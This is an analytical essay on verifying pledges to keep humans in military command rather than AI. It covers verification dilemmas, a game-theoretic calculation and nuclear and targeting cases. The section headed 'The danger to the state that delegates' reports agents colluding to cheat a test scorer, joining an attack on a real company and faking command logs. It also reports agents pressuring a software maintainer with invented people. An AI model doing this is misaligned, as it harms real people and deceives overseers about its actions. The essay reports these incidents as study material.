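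Unlike the other layers, the three that rely on people can draw on what insiders know. A staff officer knows roughly how long he has to consider a recommendation and what happens to colleagues who reject one, and an engineer knows whether the system has a mode that skips the human. Baker and colleagues consider these layers relatively simple and nearly ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Insiders also eventually exposed the Soviet program.

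### Daley's warning about better monitoring

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better monitoring technology will make agreements easier. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers a treaty under which the United States and China would have to declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it.

To check a declaration, monitors would want to know how many chips a country has, how it connects them and how busy they are. They could learn from the same data how fast the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Better analysis makes monitors better both at checking the declaration and at uncovering these secrets. The inspected country also has to worry about what an enemy might extract from stored data with the software available ten years from now.

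Daley thinks this can reinforce itself. A country that fears spying restricts what it hands over. The other side then becomes less certain that the country is complying, and politicians who dislike the treaty demand more proof. Providing it requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. So technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, and there was no scientific way to choose between them. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

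His remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring should reveal only the one fact that matters, and the inspected country should be able to confirm that the monitor learned nothing else. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government.

The cycle could be avoided if engineers made filtering reliable faster than analysts learned to infer things from small amounts of data. Monitoring would then become more acceptable over time, which is why Baker and colleagues put much of their effort into confidential methods. But Daley is right that detection cannot be the only measure of progress.

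He writes about training runs, but his argument is stronger for military command. The size of a training run is a number, which a well-designed device might report while hiding everything else. No such number shows whether officers really decide. To prove that they do, a military would have to reveal what they see, how long they take and when they overrule the machine. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want exactly that information, and a filter could hide almost none of it without also removing the evidence that the officers decide.

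### The comparison with biological weapons

A hidden biological program leaves more signs than a hidden transfer of military decisions from people to machines. Western experts who got inside Soviet sites noticed test chambers and safety precautions that did not fit the official story. A visitor to a headquarters would see officers in front of screens whether or not they were deciding anything. Speed might be the most useful sign. If a fleet in an exercise answered each new threat faster than people could discuss it, a rival could infer that people were not making the decisions. But a commander who expected to be watched could build in a delay.

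As in the 1960s, the United States also reveals much more in public documents than its rival does. Chinese analysts can read the Pentagon's directive, the Senate's draft bill and a senator's letter complaining that the president wants weapons in the field sooner, while Americans have nothing comparable on China. The American documents would give Beijing a fair idea of American policy, but not of what American officers would do in the first hour of a war.

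The number of possible defectors is harder to compare. A biological program needed a large staff, but the Soviet Union told most of those workers very little. A secret setting for use in a crisis might need only a handful of programmers and generals, with no factory staff to grow suspicious. If officers routinely approved decisions without exercising judgment, they would all know. But a defecting officer would have no formula or production figures to bring as evidence. If he said that he and his colleagues clicked "approve" without thinking, his government would blame his own poor performance.

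The involvement of private companies makes it slightly more likely that outsiders could tell. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI. Company employees change jobs, and in democracies they can talk to reporters. This again would reveal more about the United States than about China or Russia, and the military would in any case control the final setting.

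A secret biological weapons program and a broken pledge to keep humans in military command differ most in how likely an accident is to expose them. Years after the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team could still trace the deaths to a military site from where the victims had been. A missile that hits the wrong target leaves the same crater whether an AI system or an officer made the mistake. The government can blame human error, and it may have an officer's signature to support the story. A mistaken nuclear launch would be impossible to hide, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. If somebody caught a false alarm in time, people outside the headquarters might never hear of it.

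Engineers can take apart a captured drone and look for software that selects targets, but for command systems the evidence would be in logs held by the responsible government. A congressional committee might obtain American logs, as the Senate inquiry of 1975 uncovered the CIA's hidden stock of toxins, but someone would have to smuggle logs out of Russia or China.

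## When a rival's hidden cheating should change the decision

If the United States and China cannot see whether officers or AI systems make the decisions in each other's headquarters, each has to guess, but a wrong guess does not always matter. In 1969 most of Nixon's advisers thought American biological weapons would be useless even if a rival cheated, but they did not think the same of chemical weapons. A simple calculation shows why doubt about a rival can settle some decisions but not affect others.

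### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a state scores each outcome by its own interests. As an illustration, it might assign 4 if both sides keep human judgment, 3 if it alone delegates to AI, 2 if both delegate, and 0 if it alone refrains. Mutual restraint comes first because neither side's AI can then start a war by mistake. Refraining alone comes last because the state would have to fight a faster enemy.

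Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its promise. If the state refrains, its average score is 4p. If it delegates, it scores 3 against an honest rival and 2 against a cheat, for an average of p + 2. Refraining is therefore better only when p is greater than two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to comply should delegate (2.6 points against 2.4), even though it would prefer both sides to keep their promises. If the rival has the same scores and the same doubts, it will delegate too, and each will score 2 instead of 4.

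Nixon's advisers in effect gave refraining alone a score of 3, because Soviet biological weapons were a danger that American ones would not have reduced. With only that number changed, refraining averages p + 3, which beats p + 2 whatever the rival does.

In the opposite case, a state that refrains alone still scores 0, but one that delegates alone scores 5, perhaps because faster command would win it a war. Delegating then averages 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every probability p. Proof of the rival's honesty would not give the state a reason to refrain, because it would score 5 by delegating and only 4 by refraining.

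| Case | Both refrain | State alone delegates | Both delegate | State alone refrains | When to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust matters | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | If compliance is more than two-thirds likely |
| Restraint is safe alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Always |
| Cheating pays | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never |

The last row assumes that the state decides only once. Governments that deal with each other for years can restrain themselves for fear of retaliation, even when each would gain from a single violation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led the other to violate them too. Democracies were somewhat slower to follow, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Fear of retaliation prevents violations only if the other side would notice them. Bombed cities and gassed soldiers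 are hard to miss, but secret delegation might go unnoticed for the whole war.

### How far evidence can change the odds

Suppose a government thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that its rival is honest, and its intelligence services spend a year looking for signs of delegation. They have a 95 percent chance of finding nothing if the rival is honest, since they occasionally misread innocent activity, and an 85 percent chance if it is cheating, since outsiders can hardly see a software change.

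Of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be honest and 700 would be cheating. A year of searching would find no sign of cheating in 285 of the honest rivals and 595 of the cheats. Of the 880 rivals that look clean, 285 would be honest, or 32 percent. Finding nothing therefore raises the government's confidence that a rival is honest by two percentage points, from 30 percent to 32 percent.

A suspicious sign would have a larger effect. The searchers would find such a sign for 15 of the honest rivals and 105 of the cheats, so finding one would lower the government's confidence that its rival was complying from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. With evidence this poor, a government gains trust much more slowly than it can lose it.

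Better evidence helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. If the government saw evidence twice as likely to come from an honest rival as from a cheat, its confidence that the rival was honest would rise from 30 to 46 percent, still well short of two-thirds. To pass two-thirds, it would need evidence more than about 4.7 times as likely to come from an honest rival. Fourteen clean years like the one above would be enough if each year were an independent test, but a cheat who hid his software well in the first year would probably hide it well in the second.

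A government can also reduce the trust it needs by limiting the harm it would suffer if the rival cheated. If refraining while the rival cheated scored 1.6 instead of 0, the probability it would need to assign to the rival's refraining would fall from 67 percent to 29 percent. The suspicious government could then refrain without learning anything new about its rival.

The danger of delegating has a similar effect. If both outcomes in which the state delegates are reduced by one point, to allow for the chance that its own AI does something disastrous, the required belief falls to one-third. If they are reduced by two points, delegation is never the better choice, however much the state distrusts its rival. The danger from the rival's AI does not affect this comparison, because the state would face it either way.

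### What delegation adds to AI advice

Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, told commanders in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. He has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth was arguing for faster adoption of AI, not for removing officers from decisions. But a military that hurries its tests will know less about when its officers should overrule the AI.

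There is some evidence that AI makes a military faster. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American forces used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and that this greatly reduced targeting time. However, Iran was a much weaker opponent, so the war is a poor guide to how a slower military would do against an equal. AI presumably saved much of that time by sorting intelligence, which it can do before an officer decides anything.

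Under a pledge to keep humans in command, a state can still use AI, as long as an officer can refuse its advice. The state gives up only the advantage it would gain by removing that officer. If the AI cuts a day's analysis to ten minutes and the officer takes another five, the state loses five minutes. That delay could be fatal when missiles are approaching a ship, but it hardly matters when the target is a bridge that will still be there tomorrow.

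Keeping humans in command would become a greater disadvantage if AI came to have much better judgment than officers, even when officers had plenty of time to decide. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, an officer who overrules the AI will usually be making a mistake.

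The best reason to doubt that biological weapons are a good precedent is that by 1969 the United States had long experience with them, and nobody expected them to become indispensable two years later. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that banning a weapon may be easier before militaries rely on it. Together these findings favor making the pledge to keep humans in command soon. They also suggest that a government that makes the pledge because it gives up little military advantage may abandon it if that advantage grows.

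Even if a system outperformed experts on average, that would not settle the matter. Wars rarely repeat, so there are few results by which to judge a system's advice on starting or widening one. Agahi points out that a system can be good at detecting missile launches but still lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. Earlier claims for military AI have also not always held up. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Those tools were much cruder than today's, so the finding supports testing more than it counts against current systems.

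### The danger to the state that delegates

A highly capable system can also do things its owner never authorized. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were taking a cybersecurity test in separate environments. They used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Some agents faked records of the commands they were running, although the investigators rarely saw signs that agents wanted to deceive humans.

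Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in nine of those 10 runs, out of 43 runs with that model in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

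*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

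These incidents are limited evidence about war. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and could not say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. A military would presumably test a command system more carefully than a laboratory tests an experimental agent.

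But war has some of the same conditions. A command system would have a hard objective, wide access and an enemy trying to block every ordinary way to reach it. If its developers had trained it in war games, it might mistake a real crisis for another exercise, much as Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. And if it could falsify its own records, the officers supervising it might not find out what it had done until after the damage.

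These incidents happened after Hegseth wrote his memo, and they are a reason to give imperfect alignment more weight than he did. They justify lowering the scores for delegating in the illustrative calculation, though nobody knows by how much. The scores should be lowered most where a single unauthorized act could start a war, and less where a mistake would waste one interceptor missile.

Keeping an officer in place does not remove the danger either. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which attributed the strike to flawed intelligence,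 old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

If Petraeus is right, the strike may have complied with a pledge that a human must approve every attack. The software maintainer stopped the malicious code because he had time to read it and was free to reject it. An officer without the time or staff to check a target offers much less protection.

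The dead at Minab were Iranians, so a government that counted only its own interests would give their deaths too little weight when deciding whether to delegate. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, still responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Using AI to verify intelligence is reasonable if someone still checks when the AI finds nothing wrong.

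### Whether nuclear weapons are still a fallback

The United States relied on its nuclear threat when it gave up biological weapons. A nuclear threat can also protect a state that keeps humans in command, but only against some kinds of cheating.

The argument for keeping a pledge even if a rival secretly cheats works best for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a secure second strike as the assurance that a state can retaliate after an enemy's nuclear attack. A state with that assurance loses little if its rival secretly lets AI decide when to launch, so it has little reason to do the same.

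A small nuclear power that could lose all its missiles in one attack is in a worse position. It might want AI to launch them on warning, before they were hit, and refraining alone could score close to 0 for that state. Larger powers could also lose their assurance that they could retaliate if a rival learned to track their submarines. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its end removes one limit on the forces those submarines might have to survive, though it does not make the submarines easier to find.

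Nuclear weapons are a much poorer fallback in a conventional war. No president would start a nuclear war over a lost destroyer, and a rival would know that. The threat of nuclear retaliation becomes more believable as the losses grow, so it limits what a state could lose by being the only side to refrain, perhaps to a fleet or an ally's territory. That is better than national destruction, but few governments would accept it to keep a promise their rival had broken.

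Relying on this threat is also risky. General Wheeler feared being left with only drastic responses. That problem is more serious here than it was for biological weapons, because a state whose officers kept losing to a faster enemy would come under growing pressure to threaten nuclear war.

### How fast a state could catch up

A state that refrains can also protect itself by staying able to reverse its decision quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about that long. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center would take 12 months. He also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

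These figures are for training models, which a pledge to keep humans in command would not restrict. A state could keep its pledge and still build the best models in the world, so it would already have capable models if it found its rival cheating. Testing a model in command and teaching officers to work with it would take longest, but a state that already used the model as an adviser would have done most of this work. The model would already be receiving reports and proposing orders, and officers would know how it tends to respond.

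The state would therefore catch up much faster than the United States could have reopened the Pine Bluff plant. That speed makes refraining alone less dangerous in a war that lasts months, but it helps little in a war decided in the first two days, since the state might learn of the cheating only from its first defeats. Daley makes a similar point about AI training, where discovering a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it comes too late to serve as a warning.

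The pledge may also look different from Washington and Beijing. China is behind, so if it discovered American cheating, it would have to make up for weaker models as well as a late start. The United States would have less to fear from Chinese cheating but might hope to gain more from its own. Daley argues that a leader who expects a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. In the table's terms, China could worry about scoring 0 while the United States hoped to score 5. In that case, better evidence of compliance would persuade only China.

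A seven-month lead does not look lasting enough to justify that hope. It might be enough if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the country behind could never catch up. But that lead would come from the research, and the country ahead could keep officers in command without losing it.

### Nuclear launch, targeting and campaign planning

The decision to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to the biological case, so a state with a secure second strike should keep that decision in human hands whatever its rival does. This should also be the easiest pledge for the Pentagon to keep at present. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis and other operations. Work on nuclear uses continues, however, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into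 Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the safeguards to manage it do not yet exist.

A state can use AI in early warning and still leave the launch decision to humans. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles or detect a faulty sensor. Faulty equipment has caused nuclear false alarms, so a state that refused this help might make an accidental war more likely. A state that used AI would still need people who could question its warnings, particularly when the AI assigned a warning high confidence but the political situation gave no reason for an attack.

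In conventional war, whether a rival's hidden cheating should change the decision depends on the target. When a ship at sea defends itself against a salvo of missiles, a few seconds can decide whether it survives, and there are few civilians to hit by mistake. A state might be foolish to be the only one that refrains from delegating that decision to machines, and it might delegate even if it trusted its rival. For attacks on buildings, a commander usually has hours or days. The school at Minab was not going to move, and the United States would have lost very little by checking longer. A state should keep real human judgment over such targets whatever its rival does.

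Fast battles on land, where targets move and civilians are nearby, fall between these extremes. In these battles, the state's belief about its rival could justifiably change its decision. The state should also consider what it is attacking. An AI system that attacked a radar station as an ordinary target might destroy part of the enemy's nuclear warning network, and the enemy could take this for the start of a nuclear attack. The state should treat the decision to attack such targets like the launch decision.

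Campaign planning, which means deciding where and when to fight over weeks or months, leaves the most time for people to think and is where better judgment would matter most. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, think the Pentagon's push to adopt AI is already changing who has the authority to make decisions. For now, a general can question an AI system's plan and change it, so a rival that secretly let its AI plan alone would gain little. If the AI became much better than the general, the rival would gain more, and the general would have a good reason to approve every plan without changes. By then the state would have delegated planning to the AI, even if it had pledged to keep humans in command.

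A military doesn't need to know anything about its rival to find out how close it is to the point where hidden cheating should change its decision. It can record each plan a general rejects in an exercise, play out both that plan and the one the general chose, and count how often the general was right.
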